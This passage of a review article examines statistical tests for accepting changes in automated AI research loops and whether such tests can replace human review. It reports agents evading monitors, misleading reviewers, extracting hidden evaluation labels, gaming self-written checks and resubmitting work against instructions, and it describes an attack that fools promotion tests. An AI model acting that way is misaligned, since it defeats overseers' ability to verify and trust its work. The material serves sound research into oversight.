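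*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses such a test, based on betting. The loop starts with a stake of 1 and bets half its current stake on the candidate at every disputed item. The stake grows by 50% if the candidate is right and shrinks by 50% if the current system is right. The loop promotes the candidate if the stake reaches 20, for example after eight wins in a row, and rejects it if the items run out first. If the candidate is no better than the current system, the bets are fair at best, and a player who starts with 1 and makes fair bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The loop therefore promotes such a candidate at most 5% of the time, no matter when it stops testing.

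ZayxShawn varied the error level and the number of items but not the size of the bet, which matters a lot for small gains. With bets of half the stake, a candidate that wins 55% of the disputed items has at most a 16% chance of ever reaching 20, even with unlimited items, because each loss shrinks the stake too much. If the systems differ on 10% of items, that candidate is a full percentage point better. With bets of a tenth of the stake, it would typically pass after about 600 disputed items.

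ZayxShawn tested PACE on loops that edit the prompts of small Qwen2.5 models. The tests used 40 questions to decide on promotions and 120 others to check them afterwards. In one setting, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so there was exactly one large improvement to find. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a loop that kept every gain made 3.4 promotions per run, 42% of them false. The loop using PACE made only the correct promotion. Both loops ended with the same accuracy, 57 points higher than at the start.

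In the other setting, the models' answers were partly random and there was no large improvement to find. The loop that kept every gain made 13 to 21 promotions per run, of which 72% to 100% were false, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. PACE made fewer than one promotion per run. An ordinary paired test of fixed size did about as well as PACE in both settings, so most of the benefit seems to come from using a statistical test at all. Stopping tests early reduced evaluations by about 18% compared with the loop that kept every gain.

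PACE's guarantee applies to each candidate separately, so false promotions can still add up over a long run. The guarantee also does not cover adaptive reuse.

### REUSE: one guarantee for the whole run

Sun and colleagues designed the REUSE method to close both gaps. With at least 95% probability, every promotion in the run is a real improvement, even though all rounds use the same evaluation set.

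1. The agent proposes candidates using separate development data and the earlier promotion decisions. It never sees a score from the evaluation set.
2. A program runs the sign test for each candidate against the current system.
3. A candidate passes if its p-value is below a level that depends on the round, the number of earlier promotions and the number of candidates.
4. If several candidates pass, the program promotes the one with the largest measured gain, and tells the agent only which one it promoted.

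The evaluation set can influence the candidates only through the list of earlier decisions, so the counting argument behind the one-bit scheme works here too. REUSE applies a weighted Bonferroni correction to all candidates in all possible lists, including the many that never occur. At round t, after p promotions and with K candidates per round, the level for each test is

level = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

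where α is the overall error probability and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p promotion rounds from the t − 1 earlier ones. The first two factors divide the budget over rounds and promotion counts. Because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 + … adds up to 1, the total never exceeds α, however long the search.

Take round 50 with three earlier promotions, eight candidates and an overall error of 5%.

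| Part of the divisor | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 50 × 51 | 2,550 |
| Number of earlier promotions | 4 × 5 | 20 |
| Possible promotion histories | 18,424 choices of rounds × 8³ choices of candidates | 9,433,088 |
| Candidates in this round | 8 | 8 |

The product is about 3.8 trillion, so the level for each test is 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Half of that level goes to the sign test and half to a lower bound on the size of the gain.

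Sun and colleagues also estimate the smallest true gain that the loop can reliably detect:

smallest detectable gain = √(2 × d × ln(2 / level) / n)

Here d is the share of items on which the systems differ and n is the number of items. With d = 10%, the approximate formula requires a lead of 5.7 points for 2,000 items and 2.6 points for 10,000. For 2,000 items, the exact test requires 154 wins on the 200 disputed items, a lead of 5.4 points.

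The requirement rises with each promotion. At round 50 with 2,000 items, the formula gives 3.8 points if the loop has promoted nothing and 7.9 points after ten promotions.

Some of this severity is unavoidable, because an agent can learn enough from promotion decisions alone to pass a test without improving. Sun and colleagues prove this with an attack in which the agent submits changes that combine a tiny real gain with a neutral alteration, which raises some scores and lowers others without helping on average. The agent adjusts the real gain so that a candidate passes only if the alteration happens to raise the average score on the evaluation set. After enough promotions, it combines many such alterations into one candidate with no true gain but a large measured one. To prevent this, the required evidence must grow at least roughly in proportion to the number of promotions. The proof uses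 graded scores and a particular class of promotion rules, so it does not rule out a more lenient method for pass/fail items.

Testing less often makes the requirement much lower. If the loop uses development data to pick one candidate before each test, K falls to 1, and rounds without a test don't count. For the fourth test after three promotions, the level is then 0.0125% instead of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The table shows the lead each rule requires when the systems differ on 10% of the items.

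| Rule | Lead needed, 2,000 items | Lead needed, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Keep any gain | one item | one item |
| Sign test at 5% | 1.3 points | 0.5 points |
| Bonferroni for 1,600 tests | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| REUSE, round 50, three promotions, eight candidates | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| REUSE, fourth test, three promotions, one candidate | 2.8 | 1.2 |

### The forest-cover experiment

Sun and colleagues compared promotion rules in the forest-cover loop, using a 7-billion-parameter model as the proposer. They ran every rule 30 times with each size of evaluation set and counted a promotion as false if it brought no gain on the held-out examples. Gains are in points of accuracy over the starting system, and false promotions are totals across the 30 runs.

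| Rule | Gain, 2,000 items | Promotions per run | False promotions | Gain, 10,000 items | False promotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the best of eight | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 7.19 | 71 |
| Paired test at 5% | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 7.23 | 3 |
| Paired test with Bonferroni | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 6.90 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 7.19 | 0 |

With 2,000 items, the Bonferroni rule promoted nothing in 10 of the 30 runs. The rule may require a lead of nearly three points, which a change to one or two settings rarely produces.

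The simple paired test made far fewer false promotions than it would in the worst case, where every useless candidate is exactly as good as the current system. In practice, many changes to a working system make it worse, and those candidates seldom pass the test.

REUSE's advantage over the Bonferroni rule comes largely from how the search used the development data. All the agents saw scores on 20,000 development examples, but only the REUSE agent built up a draft on them, and the draft had to clearly beat the current system on those examples before the loop tested it on the evaluation set. In a follow-up with ten new runs, this led to about four tests per run. Each test judged several improvements together, so the gains were large enough to pass. Sun and colleagues also tried a version without drafts that tested one candidate every round, and with 2,000 items it made only one promotion per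 run, fewer than the Bonferroni rule. The comparison does not include a Bonferroni rule with the same drafts, which might have done about as well as REUSE.

REUSE also reports a guaranteed minimum for the total gain. With 2,000 items, the true gain is 7.02 points, and adding up the lower bounds for each promotion guarantees 0.92 points. Comparing the final system directly with the starting system guarantees 3.10, because the loop subtracts one safety margin instead of one for each promotion. With 10,000 items, the direct comparison guarantees 5.33 of 7.19 points.

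### When does a false promotion matter?

Keeping the best of eight made 75 false promotions out of 390, yet its average gain was about the same as REUSE's. Its median run gained more, 7.2 points against 6.9, but four REUSE runs that gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points raise REUSE's average.

The task helps to explain why the errors did so little damage. The worst false promotion lost 0.89 points, and the agent could adjust only about ten settings. No run under any of the other rules gained more than 7.44 points, and many stopped just short of that, so there seems to have been a ceiling that a loop could reach in several ways. A loop that accepts a bad change has most of its 200 rounds to recover. An experiment with one data set, one small proposer and a short list of settings can't show what happens when an agent rewrites thousands of lines of code, where a bad change may be much harder to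 undo.

If the operators care only about final performance, a 5% test can be too strict. Suppose candidates are on average as good as the current system, and true gains and the noise in measured gains both have a standard deviation of 1 point. By the shrinkage formula given earlier, a candidate with a measured gain of 0.5 points has an expected true gain of 0.25 points. Its p-value is 31%, so the test rejects it, even though promoting it would help on average. ZayxShawn likewise advises against PACE when real gains are tiny and missing one is worse than a wrong promotion.

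The result reverses if most changes do harm and the noise is large. Suppose the average candidate is 1 point worse than the current system, true gains vary by only 0.5 points, and the noise is 2 points. A candidate with a measured gain of 2 points then has an expected true gain of −0.8. This resembles ZayxShawn's setting without real improvements, where the smallest model lost 4.9 points. A loop is likely to reach this point late in a search, after it has found the easy gains.

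False promotions matter more when people treat individual promotions as findings. Under the best-of-eight rule, a reader who assumed that each promoted change helps would be wrong about one time in five, even though the final system is good. If other researchers build on these changes, the errors spread beyond the original loop.

Useless changes also accumulate. In a code base, unlike in a list of ten settings, each one leaves extra code that people have to understand and later changes have to work around. The best-of-eight loop made four times as many promotions as REUSE for the same final gain, though some of the extra promotions were small but real improvements.

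Sun and colleagues also ran REUSE with a much weaker development screen, with and without its test on the evaluation set. The test rejected all nine candidates that were no better, while the version without it made six false promotions in ten runs. In this task, the test made the record of improvements more reliable but did not noticeably improve the final system.

### Fresh data or a looser guarantee

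*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, SGM, that limits the chance of accepting any false improvement during a run to a fixed error budget. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. SGM replaces the proof with a statistical test on fresh data. The operators freeze the candidate, reserve part of the error budget, and only then draw the test data. The k-th test can receive the overall budget divided by k(k + 1), so the tenth test of a run with a 5% budget has a significance level of 0.045%. Failed and interrupted tests count too, and restarting the program must not reset the counter.

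Using fresh data removes the need to hide scores, but SGM needs a lot of it. Wu and colleagues give a simple formula for a sufficient sample size. If a candidate is 1 point better and the operators want an 80% chance of detecting this in the tenth test, the formula gives about 330,000 items. It does not account for the two systems agreeing on most items. A sign test would need about 17,000 items if the systems differ on 10% of them, which is still a lot for one decision.

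Wu and colleagues allow operators to draw new random samples from a fixed pool. The test is then valid for accuracy on that pool, but a loop that has adapted to the pool's quirks will pass the test even if its changes don't help anywhere else. The method has had little testing on real learning systems. The demonstration with a trained image classifier consisted of two tests, of which one passed and one failed. In one simulation, 76.5% of runs that promoted candidates after a quick check on eight tasks promoted at least one that brought no improvement.

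Guarding against even one false promotion requires very strict tests in long runs. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) instead limits the expected share of promotions that do more than a tolerated amount of harm. Its method, TRUST, divides an error budget across the run's tests and makes later tests more lenient after each promotion. The same share of the budget gives a test a significance level of 0.5% before the first promotion and 3% after five. A language model judges how promising each candidate looks and adjusts its share of the budget accordingly.

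In experiments with two language models on three benchmarks for question answering and programming, 2.8% of TRUST's promotions made the system worse, compared with 45.6% for a loop that kept every gain. TRUST also had the highest average final gain, 24.8 points. But it reuses its evaluation data, and its guarantee assumes that reuse inflates a harmful candidate's scores by no more than a limit the operators choose. If they set the limit too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and they may have no way to notice.

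### Keeping the checks out of the agent's reach

All these tests assume that the agent can't change the evaluator. Wu and colleagues require operators to protect the evaluation program, the test data and the record of the error budget from changes by the candidates. If an agent revises its own test suite along with its code, passing a test is weak evidence that the code has improved.

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that agents that write their own checks could improve their results on those checks without improving the strategy they deployed. The gap between check results and real performance varied with the agents' ability, and weaker agents often overwrote useful strategies while keeping easy tests. Asking an agent to check itself more carefully may not help, because the same misunderstanding can shape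 both the solution and the test. Guo and colleagues propose a safeguard, SEAL, that doesn't rely on the agent to evaluate itself honestly.

A *sealed audit* scores the system on data that the agent can't see. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, examine a reward based on such an audit for agents that learn to predict their environment. The reward is the decrease in the agent's prediction error on the audit, so an increase gives a negative reward. Suppose the error goes from 10 to 12 and back to 10, twice. The signed changes add up to zero, but an agent credited only for decreases would collect 4 points for ending where it began. A research loop that adds up the measured gains of its promotions has a similar problem if some promotions undo others unnoticed, so comparing the final system with the first one is safer.

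In Mittal and Gupta's experiments, an attacker who saw only the scores could still exploit a reusable audit. Each of four defenses kept the attack within the theoretical limit: drawing fresh subsamples, rounding the scores, applying the Ladder's rule, and releasing only one score.

None of these methods corrects metric error. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) adds a check on the evaluator. For each frozen candidate, the automated evaluator and a trusted procedure, such as careful human grading, both score the same separate sample of answers. The difference between their scores estimates how much the evaluator favours that candidate. In the earlier chatbot example, the automated grader scores C, which gives long answers, 1 point above A on fresh questions. Careful graders would score it 4 points below A, revealing the 5-point error.

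Lonkar repeats the calibration for every candidate, because a change in style can alter how the evaluator responds. Under the general inequality he uses, estimating the evaluator's error to within 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 9,600 paired gradings, and estimating it to within 1 point takes about 240,000. A method that accounted for the actual spread of the differences would need fewer.

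A candidate must also improve a chosen objective by a minimum worthwhile amount, must not do much worse on a list of protected abilities, and must meet fixed rules such as limits on which tools the system may use. The loop then deploys it to a small part of the system before adopting it fully. The loop measures the protected abilities against a fixed reference version. If each new version only had to be within 1 point of the previous one, 20 promotions could lower a score by 20 points without failing any test. Researchers who study updates to medical prediction models call this gradual decline "bio-creep". Lonkar has tested the framework only in a statistical simulation, so its usefulness for real agents is still unknown.

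### Checking the analysis in code

Researchers often skip the right test even when it is simple. *TACET* (Abuah, 2026) cites a survey of 180 experimental papers on language processing, of which only 63 checked statistical significance and 36 used a correct test. Tacet, a Python library, makes some of these errors impossible to overlook. The analyst declares what the systems produced and how the observations are grouped, for example that several coding tasks come from the same software repository. The library then determines which tests are suitable and rejects the others.

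Tacet also records which data an analysis read to choose its sample. An analyst can select the tasks from one repository without looking at any results, but selecting the tasks that a system failed requires reading results. Tacet permanently marks a sample chosen that way as based on all the results that were read. The analyst can then no longer use the more lenient tests reserved for comparisons planned in advance, whether or not they meant to cherry-pick.

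Testing each claim uses part of an error budget. A supported claim restores some of the budget and an unsupported one does not, so the order of the claims matters. In one of Abuah's examples, two claims have p-values of 0.002 and 0.014. Tacet accepts both if it tests the stronger one first. In the opposite order, the weaker claim fails and uses up part of the budget, and Tacet accepts only the stronger one. The 134 entries on the public leaderboard of the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified imply 8,911 claims that one system beats another. Tacet supported none of these claims under either of two orders fixed without regard to the results, but a random order could support up to several hundred. An analyst who tried many orders and reported the one that supported the most claims would again be selecting on luck.

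A strict promotion test can be impossible to pass when evaluation items are grouped. If an evaluation set has 2,000 coding tasks from 12 repositories, tasks from the same repository may tend to pass or fail together, so the sign test can't treat them as independent coin tosses. A test that treats each repository as one unit has only 12 tosses. Even if the candidate wins all 12, the p-value is 1 in 4,096, or 0.024%. The Bonferroni level of 0.003% for 1,600 tests is stricter than that, as is REUSE's level in the worked example, so no candidate could pass either test, however good it was. Adding tasks would help only if they came from other repositories.

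## Could statistical safeguards replace human judgment in a research loop?

Every safeguard described so far works only under certain conditions, such as test items that the agent has never seen. A program can calculate the error rate that follows from those conditions. How much checking people could hand over to a program depends on whether it can also ensure the conditions hold.

### Four assumptions behind the guarantees

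| Assumption | What a program can do | What a person still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The operators fix the testing budget in advance | Count the tests and refuse to score any more | The size of the budget, and the discipline not to start over |
| Nothing about the evaluation items leaks to the agent | Block access to files and log every query | A list of the ways a leak could happen |
| The items come from the population that matters | Compare them with recent real inputs | A decision about which users and conditions count |
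| The metric captures the goal | Compare the metric with another metric | The goal |

The query budget is the easiest safeguard to automate. If only the evaluation program holds the labels, it can enforce a budget of 50 queries by rejecting the 51st, and nobody has to trust the agent. But the operator can still get around the limit by copying the data and starting a new run after a disappointing result. A company could prevent this by having another team keep the sealed test set.

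A program can also block the leaks its designers know about. Chen and colleagues used the operating system to keep their agents from accessing the hidden benchmark, but some agents tried to get past the monitors instead. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper version of their study, reports that ten of the 39 cheating methods used training data that copied a benchmark's format, and that in eight cases the agent had tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. None of these attempts reached the top three of its ranking, but the count includes only the attempts the monitor caught.

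The agents in Wen and colleagues' study extracted hidden labels from the scoring service. They changed one answer at a time, as in the simple leaderboard attack described earlier, but only on the five test examples they were least sure about. Coarser scores would have made this harder, but the researchers had not foreseen the trick. People have to anticipate such exploits before a program can be set up to block them.

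A program can only compare one measure with another, so it cannot confirm that the metric captures the goal. A person has to state the goal and grade a sample of results against it, as in Lonkar's calibration of automated graders.

### When the test record fits two opposite answers

Even leak-free tests on a sensible metric can fail to determine the right decision. In *Post-Audit Mirage*, Behera and Payal (2026) imagine an agent that proposes a new rule for who may access a service. The rule passes every test on stored requests, and the test record is identical in two possible worlds. In one, the rule stays harmless after deployment. In the other, different people start using a sensitive route, and the rule harms a small group of them.

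A procedure that uses only this record has to behave the same way in the harmful world and the safe one. Suppose it deploys the rule with probability p, rejects it with probability q and abstains with probability r. It is wrong with probability p in the harmful world and q in the safe one. Since p + q = 1 − r, the larger of p and q is at least (1 − r)/2. A procedure that abstains 20% of the time is therefore wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the worlds, however much it analyzes the record.

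Behera and Payal built 272 such pairs of simulated worlds and ran nine decision rules on them. Each rule made the same decisions in both worlds of every pair. This follows from how they constructed the pairs, so the experiment mainly shows that the simulation doesn't leak the answer. They don't estimate how often real updates look like this.

A human reviewer who reads the same record is in the same position. The reviewer can do better only by knowing something the record leaves out, for example that a large customer is about to change how it uses the service. This is a reason to keep a human check where reviewers have such knowledge, and to doubt its value where they see only the dashboard.

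The other way to get the missing information is to watch what happens after deployment. Behera and Payal propose a monitor that collects reports of harm and keeps an interval for the harm rate in each group of users. It approves the update once every group's interval lies below a limit, rejects it if any interval lies above the limit, and otherwise waits.

Rare groups make this slow. With two groups, an overall error probability of 5%, and a true harm rate 2.5 points below the limit, the monitor needs about 19,000 outcomes from each group by their formula. If one group makes up 2% of users, collecting that many takes almost a million observations. In their simulations, which stopped at 20,000 observations, the monitor became reliable in only four of 18 combinations of margin, group size and missing data.

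The monitor also works only if harm rates stay stable, missing reports are unrelated to harm, and someone has listed the groups in advance. Harm to an unlisted group does not affect the decision.

### How much fresh data does a confirmed gain cost?

Where the assumptions do hold, the amount of evaluation data limits what a loop can confirm. Let g be the candidate's true gain and d the share of items on which it and the current system differ. *PolyRoute* (2026), which introduces a twelve-language benchmark, gives the smallest gain that a paired test on n items can reliably detect as 3.42 × √(d/n). The 3.42 is the sum of two numbers: a result needs a lead of 2.58 standard errors to pass the test, and a further 0.84 gives a real gain an 80% chance of passing. A candidate exactly as good as the current system passes about once in 200 tests. Solving for n gives

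items needed = 11.7 × d / g²

In the last column of the table, each of 100 decisions gets its own fresh items, and the test is stricter to keep the chance of any false promotion in the whole run below 5%.

| True gain | One decision, systems differ on 4% of items | One decision, 10% | One decision, 20% | 100 decisions, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,200 | 2,900 | 5,800 | 430,000 |
| 1 point | 4,700 | 11,700 | 23,400 | 1.7 million |
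| 0.5 points | 18,700 | 46,700 | 93,400 | 6.8 million |

Many evaluations are much smaller than this. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compares methods on 150 questions and estimates that it can typically detect only differences of at least five to six points. On one 322-item test set in *PolyRoute*, the top five fine-tuned systems differ by at most 2.8 points, which is less than the smallest detectable difference between them, 3.6 points.

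The operators may need more items than the table shows. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, the true errors would be 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones, and the operators would need about three to six times as many items. This estimate assumes that adding items reduces the extra noise, which is not true of every source of noise.

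Small gains also get harder to confirm as systems improve. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) notes that a few thousand items can show an improvement from 80% to 81%, but that showing one from 98% to 98.1%, the same relative reduction in errors, takes about a hundred times as many. The formula above gives ten times as many if the systems' disagreements shrink in proportion to their errors.

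Suppose a company collects 10,000 new labelled items a month and its systems differ on 10% of them. Each month it can confirm about three gains of 2 points. Confirming a gain of 1 point takes five weeks of data, and half a point takes almost five months. Testing candidates that turn out to be useless also uses up items.

A loop that runs ten times faster gives the company ten times as many candidates but no more capacity to check them, so none of these figures change. If the typical gain halves, each test needs four times as many items and confirms half as much improvement, so the total improvement the company can confirm per month falls to an eighth. One company already has tens of thousands of agents at work, so a shortage of candidates is unlikely.

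Operators can get more out of their data in three ways, each with a drawback. They can reuse one set under a strict rule such as REUSE, but in the earlier example, a set of 10,000 items still required a lead of at least 1.2 points. They can have a language model write new items, but those items don't come from real users. They can also test several changes together. At 10% disagreement, ten changes worth 0.2 points each would need about 290,000 items apiece, while a bundle worth 2 points needs 2,900, or twice that if the ten changes together affect twice as many answers. But testing the bundle doesn't show which changes helped, and one or two of them may do harm.

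Some goals require many measurements, each of which is slow. The methods that Chen and colleagues tested took about 30 minutes to train and were scored against fixed benchmarks, so the agents could try hundreds. In the paper version, Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and that observing them reliably could take many long runs. They expect that progress on such failures may be slower than progress in capability, where feedback is easier to get.

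### Should a benchmark or a person decide?

Wen and colleagues expect people to move from doing research to designing evaluations. They think the bottleneck in alignment research (work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend) is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to finding metrics that agents can optimize without overfitting. Agents would take over the well-specified problems, leaving people more time for the vague ones.

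They also question whether agents need the taste for promising directions that experienced researchers claim to have. If taste only means picking directions that turn out well, they suggest that trying many different directions may be enough. Understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing the methods would have, but they don't expect this to last if agents optimise only for outcomes. They also note that production systems have requirements that are hard to score, such as whether a method fits the existing infrastructure.

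Chen and colleagues go further and consider work on failures that already have benchmarks comparatively safe to automate, because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". For the opposite case they cite *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Deciding what an honesty test on a small model implies about a much more capable one is such a task, while checking a proof is not. Training agents on human approval in these tasks will tend to leave the errors that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. In one of their examples, an agent names a test file "scheming_test.py",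 which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

This supports Chen and colleagues on one point, since a persuasive case for a bad method cannot raise its score on a fixed benchmark. But their benchmarks also depend on a good deal of judgment. People chose and validated them, and in some of them a language model grades the answers. Bowkis and colleagues also count inferring real behaviour from benchmark results among the hardest judgments. That inference is still needed when the human is taken out of the loop. Chen and colleagues accept much of this in the paper version, where they describe the evaluations as proxies for misbehaviour after deployment and warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

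Bowkis and colleagues also worry about combining pieces of evidence that share a hidden flaw. If a loop makes ten promotions, each with an independent 5% chance of being false because of noise, the chance that all ten are false is about one in ten trillion. But if there is also a 5% chance that the metric used for all ten misses the goal, the chance that all ten are worthless is about 5%. A statistical guarantee covers only the noise, so a long list of significant gains can make people far too confident.

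Agents may eventually design the metrics themselves. Bowkis and colleagues expect flaws in such metrics to be harder to spot than flaws in human-designed ones, and to spread to all the research that optimises against them. In one small case, though, the agents designed better metrics than the people had. Arcadia Impact's alignment team, which studies runs by groups of four to six Claude agents, asked agents to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive later training. The team's metric was so easy that the agents reached its maximum at once. They then built harder tests, improved their methods against those, and found an approach that worked. The team considers this the most successful of its three runs, and a repeat went much the same way.

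### Research without a score to climb

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that optimizing a metric is only part of research. Optimizing a metric can't determine which hypotheses an agent should consider, what evidence would settle a question, or when to give up on an approach and start again.

They tested agents on this kind of work using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a tabular model's input data no longer resemble its earlier data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 worth of model use, GPU time and internet access. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers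 as conference reviewers would.

The personas paper scored 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other paper scored 1 ("strong reject"). The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped these after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

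The agents did have a score of sorts, from a second AI agent that reviewed each draft against the conference's criteria. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also used three outside AI review tools, and in another instance of the winner's curse, both agents' final reports cited the most lenient one, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

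Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could lead to quick progress, because developers could train agents against it. Their experiment can't show whether such a reviewer exists, because both papers in it were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good.

The sample was only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team discloses that some of its core members were already known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. A rerun of the second question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one model or one set of tools. The study is good evidence about what agents could do in mid-2026 but weaker evidence about what a better metric could achieve. Kirgis and colleagues also say they don't know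 how much of AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on well-specified targets.

### How good is human judgment as a standard?

People also select on noise. A researcher who looks at the data before choosing an analysis can get a significant result without running a second one, because different data would have led to a different analysis. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the "garden of forking paths". Journals then prefer positive results, and nobody counts the candidates that failed. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration published repeats of 100 psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. The effects in the repeats were on average about half as large, a winner's curse that came entirely from human judgment.

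Expert reviewers also disagree with each other. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. If a conference accepted a quarter of its papers by lottery, a second lottery would reject three quarters of those accepted in the first. The committees were more consistent than a lottery, but the same record would be unimpressive in a research loop.

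In practice, human judges can't detect small differences either. According to *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022), an earlier analysis of machine translation found that detecting small differences between systems takes an infeasible number of human judgments. A person reading a few dozen outputs can notice that a chatbot's answers have doubled in length, but can't tell whether its accuracy has risen by half a point. Having people check promotions based on small gains therefore helps against metric error but does almost nothing about noise.

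Few studies have compared human acceptance with acceptance by metric. The closest is *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who had written them. In the main analysis, a patch first had to pass the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier.

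The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR expressed each result as a percentage of what human patches achieve. On that scale, the maintainers' acceptance rate for AI patches was 24 points below the pass rate in the automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. Some were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem.

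The tests passed patches with faults they did not measure, and the maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their projects had once accepted. Some of those rejections may have been right, since standards change. METR also points out that the agents had no chance to respond to feedback, as a human developer would, and that the newest model in the study dates from 2025. Accepting a patch also differs from promoting a candidate in a research loop. No study yet seems to have had promotion tests and human reviewers judge the same candidates from a research loop, then used later results to check which was right.

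Human reviewers can also misjudge what agents did during a run. In one run at Arcadia Impact, the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had done valuable work. But questioning the agents during the run showed that one had decided the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical versions, hoping that one would score well by luck. In another case, a researcher dismissed a whole run even though agents had spent some of their time on real work. Each run produces a couple of hundred submissions in increasingly obscure jargon, and the team suspects that researchers ask their AI tools to look for what they already expect to find.

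In the third of these runs, the AI judge scored the same text 5.75 on one occasion and 3.0 on another. The agents soon stopped improving the text and kept resubmitting it, despite instructions to stop. Such noise is a bigger problem with an AI judge than with a human one, because an agent can ask the AI judge to score the same text any number of times.

### What would justify dropping the human check?

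Operators could settle the question by recording how promotions turn out. The record should cover one class of decisions, such as prompt changes to one system, proposed by one agent and scored by one metric. A good record on prompt changes is no evidence about changes to training code.

For each promotion, the loop would record a predicted gain, discounted for luck, and the operators would later score the old and new systems on fresh items. With 60 promotions, 2,000 fresh items for each, and the two systems disagreeing on 10% of items, a single measured gain has a standard error of 0.7 points, which is too large to judge any one promotion. The average over all 60 has a standard error of 0.09 points. If the average predicted gain were 0.8 points and the measured average were 0.3, the operators would know that the loop's forecasts are inflated. This check takes 120,000 fresh items in total.

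Measuring the false-promotion rate takes more testing than measuring the average gain, because someone has to determine whether each audited promotion is false. If the operators audit 60 randomly chosen promotions and find no false ones, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%. To show that it is below 1%, they need 300 audits with no false promotions. Auditing a gain of about 1 point takes 11,700 items, so 60 audits take about 700,000. This is impractical for loops that make many tiny promotions, and their operators will have to rely on the average gain. Some of the audits also have to measure the goal in a way that the loop didn't use, such as careful grading by several people.

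The operators should also test the human check. They could run a random half of the candidates that reviewers rejected in a safe environment and compare them with approved candidates. If the rejected candidates do just as well, the reviewers add only delay. If they do worse, the difference measures how much the check helps, and the operators may be able to turn the reviewers' reasons into a new metric.

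The third kind of evidence is transfer to settings that nobody optimised for. People who did not design the metric should choose these settings after the search has ended. They should choose several, because a method can pass one hidden benchmark and fail others. Even if a method passes in ten settings without a failure, its true failure rate could be up to 26%, at 95% confidence. Few operators have even ten settings, so evidence of transfer will usually be more limited than the other two kinds.

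A record like this also goes out of date. A stronger agent may find exploits that its predecessor missed, so operators should build a new record for each new model and keep auditing a random sample after they drop the routine check. Even then, audits can miss rare disasters. A flaw that affects one promotion in 500 has a 55% chance of not appearing in 300 audits. That risk may be acceptable where operators can reverse a mistake within minutes.

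Replacing human judgment with statistical safeguards is not acceptable where a single mistake could be catastrophic. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely deploy a possibly dangerous AI system to find out whether the assessment of it was right, so there are no outcomes to record. They propose practising on questions with known answers, such as those from research that people completed after the agent's training data end. They also propose tasks that experts can grade reliably and non-experts can't, which would show whether a method of checking helps people judge work beyond their own ability. Success on such tasks would still have to carry over to systems that no expert can judge, and nobody has measurements for those systems.
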